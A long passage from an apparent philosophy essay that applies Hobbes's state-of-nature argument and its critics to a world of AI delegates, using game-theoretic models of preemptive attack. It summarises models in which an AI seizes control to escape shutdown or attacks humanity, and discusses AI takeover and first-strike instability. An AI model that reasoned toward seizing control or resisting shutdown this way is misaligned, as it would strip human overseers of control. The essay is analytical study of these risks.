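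In their example, a trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 a successful attack would have brought. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. That is true only if the parties are patient. If each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before, even endless trade is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Parties could easily be that patient from one trade to the next if they trade thousands of times a day, but not if they expect the relationship to end soon.

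When trade is worth more than 5,000, the result is an assurance game, as Salib and Goldstein point out. Contracts remove the temptation to attack, and a party's choice starts to depend on how much it fears being attacked. Trade has to be worth much more than conquest to keep frightened parties at peace. By the formula for the strike game, if continued trade is worth 5,100 to each side, a party should attack when it thinks the other is more than 9 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth 15,000, the threshold is 91 percent.

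Fear plays a much larger role in Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026). Saklakov models an AI that earns a reward r in every period, values each later period at γ times the one before, and faces a chance p in each period that humans will shut it down. The AI can seize control, which subtracts C from its total reward, and the model assumes that it always succeeds. Cooperating is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) to the AI, and seizing control at once is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C.

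With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50r and seizing control 99r − C, so the AI will seize control if the cost C is less than about 49r. If p were zero, cooperating would be worth 100r, and the AI would leave humans in charge even if C were zero. The AI is a security-seeker that would attack only because of the 1 percent risk of shutdown in each period. Saklakov adds that if a takeover would leave the AI no worse off, humans who understand this will try to shut it down first, so no peace is stable.

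### From humans and AIs to delegates

Saklakov leaves conflicts among several AI systems to future work. The two players in Salib and Goldstein's matrix are humanity and AI, so several things have to change before it describes a society of delegates.

Delegates would have a different motive for attack from Salib and Goldstein's AI, which fights because its owner would like to replace it with something more obedient. A loyal delegate has no such conflict with its principal, and no delegate owns another. It might still attack to take what another principal has, but it would gain less. The payoff of 5,000 is based on the winner getting everything that survives the war. A delegate that destroyed one neighbour would get only that neighbour's property and would still face all the others. For many pairs of delegates, then, attacking a peaceful neighbour may be worth less than peace, which would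 put them in an assurance game from the start.

Delegates lack an enforcer rather than legal rights. Principals can already make contracts, own property and sue, and the law could let delegates do these things in their principals' names, but no existing body could make a superintelligent delegate pay damages. Salib and Goldstein's remedy relies on working courts, so it cannot replace an enforcer. It does show that an enforcer too weak to stop a war might still keep the peace, if it can police small transactions and the parties value these enough.

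Trade protects only those who have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI would have no reason to spare humans if it could defeat them with trivial losses and had no use for their work or goodwill, though they think only an extraordinarily powerful AI would be in that position. A very strong delegate could be in the same position relative to a very weak one, and the inequality that Kulveit describes might then end in violence after all.

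Saklakov's model suggests how small fears could add up among many neighbours. If a delegate has 1,000 neighbours and each has a one in 100,000 chance of destroying it in a given period, its total risk is about 1 percent, as in his example. But to remove that risk it would have to take control of all 1,000, and we can no longer plausibly assume that a takeover always succeeds at a fixed cost.

### Sudden gains in power

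Simon Goldstein, the philosopher of the pair, discusses the causes of war more fully in a paper of his own. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) asks why humans and AIs with conflicting goals would fight when a settlement would spare both sides the harm of war.

The two sides might disagree about who would win a war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute. If each side believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects to get 48 percent of the total from fighting, and they can still agree on a division. If each puts its chance at 70 percent, each expects 56 percent, and no division satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because test scores don't translate into chances of victory and there have been no earlier wars with AIs to learn from. He also expects humans and AIs to interpret the same evidence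 differently. Delegates that run on similar models might differ less in their interpretations.

Goldstein's other main worry is a rapid shift in power. AI systems become more capable as developers use more computing power and data, some abilities may appear abruptly, and AI systems may help improve their successors. As in Powell's account, the side that expects to fall behind may attack while it can. The rising side can foresee this, so it has reason to strike first. Goldstein notes that human adversaries have never faced one side suddenly becoming vastly more capable. A delegate might do so in a single upgrade. A treaty is hard to reach because its terms would alter the balance of power. Permission to self-improve makes an AI stronger, and an off-switch makes it weaker.

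Goldstein mentions fear only in passing, but preventive attack of this kind is close to what Hobbes meant by anticipation. It is also the best argument here for an enforcer with wide powers, because a delegate that stands down today can't reassure its rivals about what it will do after its next upgrade. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. If delegates could secretly evade the cap, it would be no more reliable than a promise, so someone would have to inspect every delegate and be able to stop its upgrades. That inspector could still answer to a court, but it would hold much of a sovereign's power.

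One of Goldstein's concerns is weaker for delegates. He argues that enemies limit their wars by observing rules that apply to both sides, such as sparing civilians, and that AIs may have no civilians of their own. But delegates would have human principals to protect. Since each could also threaten the other's principal, both would have a reason to leave humans out of the fighting.

### What the higher power might be

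The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the strongest form of such a power a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. This is very close to a sovereign over the whole world, but it need not be a single ruler or machine. A democracy would qualify, and so would a set of global norms strong enough to secure their own enforcement. Bostrom uses the idea to think about humanity's possible futures, and his definition does not depend on mutual fear.

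In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suggested that cooperative AI systems might together restrain selfish ones by forming an "AI Leviathan", a term borrowed from Hobbes. His main worry was competition, which he expected to favour selfish systems over considerate ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, deals with rival states that have no Leviathan above them, and relies on the threat of preventive attack to deter them. Each state would refrain from seeking dominance through AI because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt.

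AI systems might also build a government for themselves. Goldstein imagines them pooling money, paying for police forces to protect them from rogue humans and rogue AIs, and eventually collecting taxes by force. He presents this as a way AIs could become organised enough to fight humanity. Loyal delegates could take the same steps for their principals, and the result would resemble Hobbes's covenant of everyone with everyone.

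### Delegates with good values

Giving every delegate good values might prevent trouble that comes from greed, malice or disloyalty, but Gregory Kavka's essay *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995) suggests that trouble could still arise. Kavka was answering James Madison's remark that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary." People who always do what they believe is right still do not know everything. They can honestly disagree about the facts and about what is right, and each will act on their own view.

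One delegate might plan to release an engineered microbe that would wipe out a common disease, and put the risk of disaster at one in a million. Another delegate, with equally good intentions, might put it at one in a hundred and feel obliged to stop the release, by force if necessary. The first would foresee this and feel obliged to defend the cure. Superintelligent delegates that shared all their evidence might agree about the risk, but they could still disagree about how much risk a cure is worth.

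Good delegates can also be uncertain about what others believe. A delegate may be sure that its neighbour means well but unsure whether the neighbour trusts it in return, and a well-meaning neighbour that mistook it for a threat might strike. Whether this doubt leads to an attack depends on how much weight a good delegate gives the other side's interests. In the first example of the strike game, a party that is struck while waiting loses 100 and the attacker gains 8. If both strike, each loses 60. An impartial delegate would wait even if it were certain of an attack, because the combined loss is 92 if it waits and 120 if both strike. A delegate that cared only about its own principal would strike if it were certain of an attack, because striking would reduce its principal's loss from 100 to 60. More generally, a delegate certain of an attack would strike if it gave the other side's interests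 less than about 59 percent of the weight it gave its own principal's. A loyal delegate might well do so, so fear can lead even fairly decent delegates to attack.

Kavka's argument also covers delegates with good values, but its main reason for government is disagreement, and fear is one of the consequences. Disagreement is a clearer reason to have a judge than to have a sovereign. Well-meaning delegates could agree to accept an arbitrator's rulings, and would usually keep to them without compulsion because they would see that fighting over every dispute is worse. They would be least willing to obey in a case like the microbe example, where a delegate may believe that a ruling is mistaken and that accepting it would kill millions. The arbitrator would need force to prevail in such a case, and the other delegates would need some reason to trust its estimate of the risk over their own.

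## The reply that fear does not make a war

Most of Hobbes's critics grant that people without a government would fear one another, but many deny that this fear would make them attack. A frightened person can run away instead, and one who stays may see that attacking a neighbour would only make more enemies.

### Running away

The French jurist Montesquieu gave the simplest reply in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748). He argues that people living before any society existed would feel mainly their own weakness. They would tremble at a moving leaf and flee from every shadow, as a wild boy found in the forests of Hanover was said to do. Each would think himself inferior to the others rather than their equal, so nobody would attack, and peace would be the first law of nature. People would soon notice that the others were equally afraid, and this, along with the pleasure of company and the attraction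 between the sexes, would bring them together.

Montesquieu thought war starts only once people live in society and lose the sense of their weakness. Each nation then begins to feel its strength, and individuals within it try to turn the advantages of society to their own profit. He thought the wish to rule over others was too complicated an idea to have come first. He also thought the locked doors and chests that Hobbes cites prove nothing about natural man, because only society gives people a reason to lock anything.

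The strike game lets a party only wait or strike, so it leaves out flight, the option Montesquieu has in mind. Adding flight can change the result. In the first example of the game, peace was worth 10, and a party was ready to strike once it put the chance of being attacked above about 5 percent. At that point striking was worth only about 4.8, and less if the danger was greater. A party that could run away and keep half the value of peace, or 5, would therefore never have reason to strike, however frightened it was.

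The people Hobbes describes usually can't run without losing a great deal, as the farmer in chapter 13 would lose his land. For Hobbes, people are in the natural condition whenever they have no commonwealth, which includes those whose government has just collapsed in a civil war. Those people have families, cattle, language and old quarrels. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, also points out that Hobbes was not describing the first human beings. Even if Montesquieu's timid forest-dweller existed, he is not a counterexample to Hobbes's claim.

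Feeling weak does not reliably make people peaceful either. Someone who would lose an open fight has the most to gain from surprise.

Delegates would skip Montesquieu's first stage. They would have a principal's home and property to guard from the start, and a fair idea of their own strength. A delegate might move its own software to another building in seconds, but its principal could not follow that quickly.

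### Property, pride and lasting relations

Jean-Jacques Rousseau developed this criticism, as the Dictionnaire Montesquieu records. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), he argues that Hobbes reached the wrong conclusion from his own principles. In the state of nature, one person's efforts to preserve himself do the least harm to anyone else's, so Hobbes should have called it the condition best suited to peace. Rousseau thought Hobbes went wrong by giving natural man many passions that only society produces.

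Rousseau also disputed what counts as a war. Two hungry people may fight over a meal, but the fight ends when one of them walks off. For Rousseau, war is a lasting condition, so it needs lasting relations between the enemies. He thought that relations between individuals outside society were too changeable for that, and that real war takes place between states. He also held that natural man is timid and learns to fight only through habit and experience.

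The two disagree less about the word "war" than it seems, since Hobbes also said that war consists in a stretch of time rather than a single battle. They differ about whether people with no government would stay near each other long enough to be enemies. Hobbes has the stronger case once people farm, because a farmer has the same neighbours every year.

Pride is a harder case, because a person who lives alone has nobody to outshine. If glory is a social passion, one of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel seems to require the society that he says is missing. Hoekstra answers that "no society" is the most extreme phrase in Hobbes's description, and that much else in chapter 13 contradicts it. People in that chapter fight over slights to their kindred, friends, nation and profession. Hobbes also says elsewhere in *Leviathan* that a man can glory in the memory of what he has done, which does not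 require an audience.

Once Hobbes's natural condition includes families and friends, though, it cannot be a war of every individual against every other. Quintaneiro (2023), in *A Revised Hobbesian Argument for Conflict Among Humans*, illustrates this objection with a father and son who each want two cups of water a day when only two are available. If they have looked after each other for years, they will agree to take one cup each and keep to it. Distrust is therefore not universal, and he concludes that Hobbes's argument fails for individuals. But he thinks a similar argument works for groups, whose members may trust one another and still fear outsiders. Montesquieu and Rousseau similarly held that nations are in a state of war.

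Delegates have nearly everything that Rousseau thought war requires. They would guard property, deal with the same parties for years, and could keep a complete record of every injury. They might lack pride, but they would still resemble his warring states far more than his solitary natural man.

### Punishment by anyone

John Locke's account is harder for Hobbes to answer because Locke's people already have property, neighbours and agreements. In the early sections of the *Second Treatise*, Locke says that the state of nature has a law, which anyone who consults reason can learn, that nobody ought to harm another in his life, health, liberty or possessions. He argues that this law would be useless if nobody could enforce it, and that since no one in this state has authority over anyone else, everyone may enforce it.

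Bystanders as well as the victim may therefore punish an aggressor, because by breaking the common rule he has shown that he is dangerous to everyone. The punishment should be severe enough to leave him worse off for the crime and to frighten others out of copying it. The victim may also take compensation. For Locke, war is an event within the state of nature, and it begins when someone uses force without right or shows a settled intention to take another person's life. He remarks that some people have confused the state of nature with the state of war, and readers usually take him to mean Hobbes.

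If Locke is right, the expected penalty that keeps the peace in the strike game need not come from a special body. In the population where a tenth were aggressors, an expected penalty of 2 was enough to make every one of them prefer peace. If punishment reduces an attacker's payoff by 10, a one-in-five chance of punishment would be enough. With 20 neighbours acting independently, each would need to respond to only about one attack in 90.

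But Locke concedes that people are bad judges in their own cases. Self-love makes them favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. He also says that a war, once begun, is likely to continue where the parties have no judge to appeal to, and that avoiding this is one great reason people enter society. He calls these problems inconveniences and considers civil government the proper remedy for them.

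A Hobbesian would say that the concession defeats the argument. An act of punishment looks much like an attack, and a bystander who misreads it may feel entitled to punish the punisher. Suppose 20 people watch each punishment, and each has a 4 percent chance of misreading it and retaliating. One just punishment then leads on average to 0.8 mistaken punishments, those lead to 0.64 more, and the total comes to about four. If the chance of misreading is 6 percent, each act leads on average to 1.2 others, and the feud can keep growing until it involves everybody. A small difference in how well people judge can therefore separate Locke's state of nature from Hobbes's. Neither philosopher could show by argument alone which of the two people would live in, and evidence from societies without a state bears on that question more directly.

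Delegates might misread events less often than people, especially if they shared their records. But a loyal delegate is designed to take its principal's side, so it would have the partiality that Locke regretted in human beings. Delegates whose principals had no stake in a quarrel would make better judges of it.

### The striker's other neighbours

Locke relies on people's willingness to do justice. Kavka reached a similar result from self-interest in his 1983 article *Hobbes's War of All Against All* and his 1986 book *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory*. If only two parties exist, the one that strikes first and wins is safe, but when there are many, a party that strikes one of them gives the rest more reason to strike it, because it has shown them what it is prepared to do.

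Suppose a party has one neighbour with a 5 percent chance of attacking it and 20 others with a 0.1 percent chance each. If it waits, the chance that at least one of them attacks is about 6.9 percent. If it destroys the first neighbour, it removes the 5 percent risk. But suppose the strike alarms the other 20 and raises each one's chance of attacking the party to 1 percent. The chance that at least one of them attacks then rises from about 2 percent to about 18.2 percent, so the party faces a higher total risk than if it had waited.

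The example favours striking, since it assumes that the strike always succeeds and the striker loses nothing by it. Even so, striking would reduce the party's risk only if the neighbour were more than about 17 percent likely to attack. With the original numbers but only five onlookers, striking would make the party slightly safer, but with six or more it would make the party less safe.

The argument assumes that the others see the attack, know who made it, and remember it. In the example, striking is the better choice if the chance that they trace the attack to the striker is below about 30 percent and an untraced attack leaves their view of the striker unchanged. But an untraced attack might make the survivors more afraid of one another, since each would be a suspect.

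The reply also assumes that the onlookers will respond with hostility. Hobbes thought that many would submit. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, he says that a reputation for power is power, because it attracts people who need protection. If 15 of the 20 onlookers joined the striker and only five became more hostile, the striker's risk would fall to about 4.9 percent, lower than if it had waited. In that case, one successful attack would help the striker make the next, which is how Hobbes describes anticipation.

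Still, Hobbes uses reasoning like Kavka's. In chapter 15 he answers the Foole, a character who says it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive in a state of war without allies, and that a known cheat can find allies only if they misjudge him. So he accepts that reputation can restrain people who have no common power over them. This restraint is narrower than the one Kavka describes, because it applies to people who break their word. Someone who attacks a stranger has broken no promise and may still look like a reliable ally.

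Kavka's other objection, in a passage from his 1986 book that Quintaneiro quotes, is that fear would not last if everyone was willing to fight but hardly anyone did. People predict what others will do from what they have done before, so even timid people would eventually stop worrying and get on with their work. Willingness to fight alone would therefore not produce the poverty that Hobbes describes. Hobbes must show that people in the state of nature would actually fight a good deal.

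Hobbes can reply that the minority who enjoy conquest would supply some real violence. A peaceful past is also poor evidence about a neighbour who is becoming much stronger, so Kavka's point works better against the fear of an imminent attack than against the fear behind a preventive one. Hoekstra adds a reason why trust may never develop. Parties can build cooperation through repeated dealings if the first few are low-risk, because each can then recover from being cheated once. But when the first mistake may be fatal and killing the other party removes a future danger, a sensible person treats each meeting as if it were the last.

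Kavka's restraint could be very strong among delegates if they can tell who attacked, because a million of them could learn of an attack within seconds and need never forget it. But an upgrade that changed what a delegate wanted or was able to do could make its good record almost irrelevant.

### Disagreement and contempt

These critics all took Hobbes to mean that danger drives people to fight. Abizadeh (2011), in *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, argues that this misreads him. On his account, Hobbes's war arises primarily from disagreement, rather than from scarcity, selfishness or a ruthless drive to survive. People are touchy about their standing, they take disagreement as a sign of contempt, and a trivial slight can make them irrationally angry. Abizadeh's later paper, *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes’s Disagreement Theory of War*, holds that Hobbes kept this view throughout his career.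 *Leviathan* drops his earlier claim that war comes mainly from vain people who want to dominate others, but it keeps the idea that people take offence at being contradicted.

Abizadeh's account of what causes war also changes the remedy. His Leviathan works mainly on people's minds. It settles the meaning of the words they fight over, keeps disagreement out of public life and suppresses subversive doctrines. It also magnifies the fear of death, so fear is part of the remedy as well as part of the danger. He thinks peace among states requires some of the same influence over character and status, as well as force.

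Much in Hobbes supports this reading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts religious and moral disagreements among the things that contribute to his war. But distrust can lead to anticipation without anyone feeling insulted. The farmer fears for his harvest and his life, and he would have the same reason to strike first if his neighbours were polite. Hoekstra treats the variety of causes as a strength of the theory. Earlier writers had described human beings as basically greedy, timid or proud, and Hobbes could show that each description leads to conflict. Conflict comes sooner in a mixed population, because the timid have the greedy and the proud to worry about. Abizadeh may well be right about which cause Hobbes put first, but the argument from fear would still stand.

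If contempt is the main cause of war, delegates have an advantage over people, because two of them can disagree about a boundary without either feeling slighted. They lose that advantage if their principals tell them to avenge insults, or if loyalty leads them to treat their principals' grievances as reasons to fight.

### Preferring peace if others do

Some philosophers support Baliga and Sjöström's claim that Hobbes's war is not a prisoner's dilemma. Moehler (2009) argues for it in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* by distinguishing two of Hobbes's laws of nature. The second law requires people to give up their right to everything if others are willing to do the same, and the third requires them to keep their agreements.

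The condition in the second law suggests an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a person would do better to keep his right even when all the others had given up theirs, so it would be odd to call that law a rule of reason for him.

Moehler also rejects a compromise that *Why We Can't All Just Get Along* (2002) defends. According to that paper, Hobbes's dominators, who enjoy conquest, act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and his moderates act as if they were in an assurance game. When a dominator meets a moderate, they play a mixture of the two games, which the paper calls an assurance dilemma.

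The mixed reading fits chapter 13 better, since both kinds of people appear there. Moehler's reading better explains why Hobbes thinks they all have reason to make peace. Neither reading allows for a dispute over something vital that cannot be shared. If two patients will die without a drug and there is only one dose, there is no peaceful outcome that both prefer to fighting.

The choice of game matters mainly for the remedy, since reassurance might be enough for moderates but dominators also need a penalty. Moehler agrees with Hobbes that once society exists, the sovereign must punish the Foole every time, if necessary by expelling or killing him, so he does not conclude that reassurance makes a sovereign unnecessary. Game theorists call this kind of punishment a grim strategy because a player who follows it never forgives.

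Developers could influence which game their delegates play. For example, they might refuse to build a delegate that attacks peaceful neighbours for gain. But a delegate that does whatever its principal wants will be a dominator if its principal is one.

### Kings and their subjects

Hobbes makes an exception to his own argument. To show that people with no common power over them are at war, he points to kings, who stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. But he adds that this does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government, because kings in this way protect the industry of their subjects. By his definition, a whole continent can be in a state of war while most of its people farm and trade in safety.

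Political theorists call the comparison between persons and states the domestic analogy. Bull (1981), a leading theorist of international relations, began with Hobbes's exception and made a wider attack on the analogy in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*. He argued that states differ from persons in two ways that matter for Hobbes's conclusion.

First, states are harder to destroy than individuals. Bull follows Spinoza in arguing that a man has to sleep every night, is often ill and eventually grows old, while a commonwealth can arrange a defence that does not depend on any one member. He also follows Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, in describing war as a series of blows with time to reconsider between them. Even a defeated state may recover, whereas Hobbes's whole argument depends on men's fear of death, which is final.

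States have also never had the equal vulnerability that makes anarchy intolerable for persons. Great powers have less to fear than small ones, and islands have often been safer than countries with long land borders. Bull considers this inequality a basic condition of the order that states have managed to create.

These differences help explain how states have lived for centuries with no government above them. Bull describes a tradition, going back to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, that sees states as members of a society. They have law, diplomacy and trade, although they interpret the rules crudely and nobody reliably enforces them. That is much closer to Locke's state of nature than to Hobbes's. But Bull thinks states still compete for gain, security and glory, and that the logic Hobbes described becomes visible in a crisis.

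Nuclear weapons are a hard test of the analogy between persons and states, because they might allow one blow to destroy a people and might make weak states as dangerous as strong ones. If persons form governments because anyone can kill them, states that faced the same danger should have been looking for a world government, but Bull observed that they were not. Many people had come to think the new vulnerability guaranteed peace, because fear of destruction kept armed states from attacking each other. In the strike game, an attack brings no advantage if the victim can still hit back with everything that matters, so vulnerability leads to Hobbes's conclusion only when striking first also brings an advantage.

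Hoekstra likewise calls Hobbes's remark about kings a crucial disanalogy, and Lechner, in *What Hobbes Really Thought About War*, thinks theorists have exaggerated how much states resemble individuals. Hobbes's causes of quarrel are mainly passions, and *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* (2023) examines whether a state can have passions, which is also in doubt for a machine.

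A delegate resembles a state in several ways. It doesn't sleep or grow old, it might run in many places at once, and some delegates could be far stronger than others. But its purpose is to protect one human being, who can die from a single blow. A delegate that survived an attack in which its principal died would have failed, so the pair is at least as fragile as the person in it. Whether the delegate can shield that person well enough to make the pair more like a state depends on technology.

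Even a perfect shield would not give principals what Hobbes's kings give their subjects, who can farm and trade because they live under one law with the people they deal with. In a kingdom of 1,000 people, one government rules both members of all 499,500 possible pairs. If each of the 1,000 had a delegate and no power ruled the delegates, every pair would be like two separate countries. A principal might live safely on what his own land and machines produced, but buying a neighbour's bread would be foreign trade. Even with Hobbes's exception, then, many principals would have to put their delegates under a common power, at least in groups, to get the security that kings provide.

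## The reply that a sovereign is the greater danger

Other critics object mainly to Hobbes's remedy. They argue that people who create a sovereign to escape many enemies of roughly their own strength would be creating an enemy that none of them could resist.

### Locke's lion

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke doubts that an absolute monarch can cure the disorder that comes from people judging their own cases. The monarch is also a man judging his own case, and he commands a multitude with nobody entitled to question him. Because he and his subjects have no common judge, Locke concludes that they are still in the state of nature with him. They are also worse off than in the ordinary state of nature, where a person may at least defend himself. Locke compares people who accept such a monarch to someone who takes care to avoid polecats and foxes but thinks it safe to be "devoured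 by lions."

Locke grants that an absolute monarch's subjects have laws and courts to settle their quarrels with one another, but he compares the monarch to a farmer who keeps his working animals from hurting each other because he profits from them. Locke later adds that it is much worse to face the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than that of 100,000 separate men, because the commander's will is no better than theirs and his force is far greater.

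This comparison depends on the odds of attack as well as on strength. Suppose that a principal's neighbours have, between them, about a 1 percent chance of killing him in a given year. A sovereign that removed this risk would make him safer as long as its own chance of killing him that year was below 1 percent. If its chance was also 1 percent, he would be equally safe either way, but humanity would have reason to prefer having no sovereign. Without one, about one person in 100 would be killed each year and the survivors could respond, whereas a sovereign would bring a 1 percent chance each year that everyone died at once.

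### Hobbes's answer, and a ruler who need not die

Hobbes anticipates this complaint in *Leviathan*. He replies in chapter 18 that human life always has some inconvenience, and that the worst any government does to the people in general is hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war. He also argues that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength lies in theirs. In chapter 19 he says that a monarch is rich, powerful and honoured only if his subjects are.

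Hobbes argued that a sovereign has a self-interested reason to treat its subjects well. This was reasonable for a seventeenth-century king, who needed people to pay his taxes and fight in his armies. It might not be true of a sovereign that ran its own factories and weapons. Such a sovereign might still treat people well because of its values, but it would lack the self-interested reason Hobbes described.

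Hobbes's comparison of tyranny with civil war also depends on how long each lasts, and civil wars usually end. Suppose a government has a 1 percent chance each year of turning into a tyranny, and a tyranny lasts 20 years on average before the ruler dies or somebody overthrows him. In the long run, people would spend about a sixth of their time under tyranny. Hobbes could plausibly say this is better than constant war. But if the tyrant never died and nobody could overthrow it, the chance of living under tyranny would be 63 percent after a century and 95 percent after three.

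Hobbes saw a ruler's death as a danger because it could return his subjects to war. He wanted rules of succession to give the commonwealth "an artificial eternity of life", which an AI sovereign might have without any rules. It might also keep the same goals indefinitely, and then the yearly 1 percent would be the wrong model. People would instead take a single risk when they set it up. They would permanently escape both civil war and tyranny if its goals were good, but would have no second chance if they were bad. Hobbes's answer might still hold in this case, but only for people who were very confident about what they were building.

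### Promises that nobody can enforce

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2003) explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* why a sovereign's promise to respect its subjects' lives and property is weak. Coase's private bargains, which Krier wants a state to guarantee, need an enforcer. Acemoglu points out that when one party to a bargain controls the state, no outside body can make that party keep its word. Rulers and subjects may therefore fail to make deals that would benefit both.

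Suppose a subject can spend 10 each year to produce goods worth 30. The ruler promises to take only 10 of the 30, which would leave the subject with a profit of 10. But once the goods exist, the ruler could take all of them. If the subject expects this, he produces nothing, and he and the ruler each miss out on a gain of 10.

Repeated dealings can give the ruler a reason to keep his promise. If the subject would stop producing after one betrayal, the ruler has to choose between 30 now and 10 every year. He keeps his promise if he values each year's income at more than two-thirds of the same income a year earlier. A king who thinks he has an even chance of losing his throne within the year would take the 30. A sovereign that expects to rule forever would probably be patient enough to take the 10, so in this respect a secure ruler is safer than an insecure one.

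But a sovereign's patience protects only subjects who are worth more to it on their land than evicted. If its own machines could use a subject's land to earn 15 a year, it would do better by evicting him, however much it cared about the future. A promise made before it took power would not stop it, since nobody could punish it for breaking the promise.

### Who decides when to obey

Jean Hampton (1986), in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition*, questions whether Hobbes's subjects could create an absolute sovereign. She argues that the right of self-defence Hobbes leaves them covers much more than fighting off an executioner, because each subject judges when his life is in danger. The sovereign then rules only as long as its subjects think its rule benefits them. If they gave up the right, the sovereign would be absolute, but people whose main aim is to stay alive would have no reason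 to agree to that. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, also saw that keeping the right undermines the sovereign, and called *Leviathan* a rebel's catechism.

Hobbes can reply that frightened people will obey in practice, whatever rights they keep. A subject who resists alone will lose, so each obeys because he expects the others to. In Hampton's own reconstruction of the argument, the ruler likewise has power because enough people go along with him. But they can also desert him, so he falls short of the sovereign Hobbes wanted.

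Hobbes thought people could not give up their instinct for self-preservation, but delegates might be able to hand over control of their weapons or accept a software change that made them obey. That would remove the practical obstacle to an absolute sovereign. A loyal delegate would still have to decide whether surrender was good for its principal. It would have to be very sure, because afterwards it could not reverse the decision or help its principal if the sovereign turned against him.

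### A state that nobody planned

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that something like a state could arise without a contract. He starts from Locke's state of nature, where people join private associations that protect their members and punish those who wrong them. When two associations disagree, they may fight. If one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to it. If each is stronger near its own base, people move or switch associations, and the two end up with separate territories. If they are evenly matched, they tire of damaging battles and agree to obey a common court. In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system, which Nozick calls a dominant protective association.

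A few people may stay outside the association and insist on doing justice for themselves. Nozick holds that the association may stop them from punishing its clients by unreliable or unfair methods. It must then compensate them for this disadvantage, and the cheapest way is to protect them too. The result is a minimal state. The association has no special right to judge other people's methods, since anyone may do so, but only the association is strong enough to enforce its judgment.

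The same process could easily happen among delegates. A stronger association offers more valuable protection, so delegates would have reason to join whichever coalition was ahead. Could that coalition then disarm everyone else? Nozick discusses preemptive attack in his sixth chapter because someone who sees a state coming might want to stop it by force. He would allow a country to attack preemptively but not preventively, partly because a distant danger is less likely to materialise, but also because growing stronger is harmless unless somebody makes a further major decision to do wrong. He thinks others may forbid such an act only if it is a planned step towards that wrong.

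By this test, a coalition could not disarm outsiders merely for being capable, nor could outsiders attack the coalition merely for recruiting. The test is harder to apply to machines. If a delegate's software already commits it to attack once it is strong enough, it has no further decision to make, so its growth is part of the attack. A rival that could read the software might justify a strike on those grounds, but any other rival would have to guess whether the commitment existed.

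Under Nozick's rule about unreliable methods, a coalition could also declare outsiders' methods of judging guilt too risky, forbid outsiders to use force against its members and offer them protection in return. The outsiders would keep their weapons but would not be free to use them against the coalition, the party they most feared. Because the coalition would decide which methods were too risky, it would be judging its own case, as Locke complained that the monarch did.

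Hobbes is much harsher to dissenters. In chapter 18, he says that once the majority has chosen a sovereign, anyone who disagrees must accept the choice or remain in the condition of war, where anybody may destroy him without injustice. For a delegate in the minority, the vote would be a serious threat.

### The danger of founding a sovereign

A party that expects to fall under another's permanent control has more reason to strike than one that merely fears a neighbour. Powell's formula for shifts in power implies that if one side's chance of winning is about to rise permanently from one half to near certainty, the other side will fight now unless war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake. The rising side would like to promise good treatment afterwards, but Acemoglu explains why that promise has little value. The rising side may also strike first, as Goldstein expects when it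 foresees an attack.

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson (2022) apply this reasoning to a single dominant AI in *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the future* published by the Foresight Institute, a research nonprofit. Several militaries can already start a catastrophic war. If one of them believes that a rival will soon control an AI able to take over the world, it has reason to destroy that rival first. They call this problem first-strike instability. It can arise even if such an AI is impossible, as long as people believe it is possible.

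Hobbes's remedy could therefore cause the war he meant it to prevent. Having everyone join at the same moment, as in his covenant, would leave nobody outside to strike, but delegates would have to trust that the others were really joining. The first large group to form would look like a threat to the rest. Outsiders might not be able to tell a defensive alliance from the beginnings of a sovereign, so they might attack either.

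Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose instead that many agents check one another within a framework of rules for voluntary dealings. An agent that is small compared with all the others combined has an interest in upholding the rules, because it gains more from trade than it could hope to seize. Their model is the United States Constitution, whose designers set institutions against each other and accepted some inefficiency to avoid tyranny. They also want computer security that holds however intelligent the attacker is, and physical defences run by parties that watch one another. Duettmann (2024), introducing an updated edition of the book, warns against solutions that centralise the capacity for violence without checks and balances.

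The proposal works as long as no agent becomes large. Duettmann and her co-authors acknowledge that agents could stop expecting to deal with each other voluntarily if one entity grew to nearly the size of the rest of the world. Somebody would then have to stop it from growing, by force if it refused. A standing coalition that did this would already be an enforcer, and one that acted on mere suspicion would be practising anticipation. The proposal does make the founding less dangerous, though, because nobody has to submit to a new supreme power and so nobody has a reason to attack one.

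### The same problem among states

States now face a version of the founding problem, because a government with a superintelligent AI might be able to dominate the rest. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a monopoly on superintelligence might allow an "unshakable totalitarian regime". They oppose an American project to gain one, partly because China would detect the project and try to stop it. As a precedent, they note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

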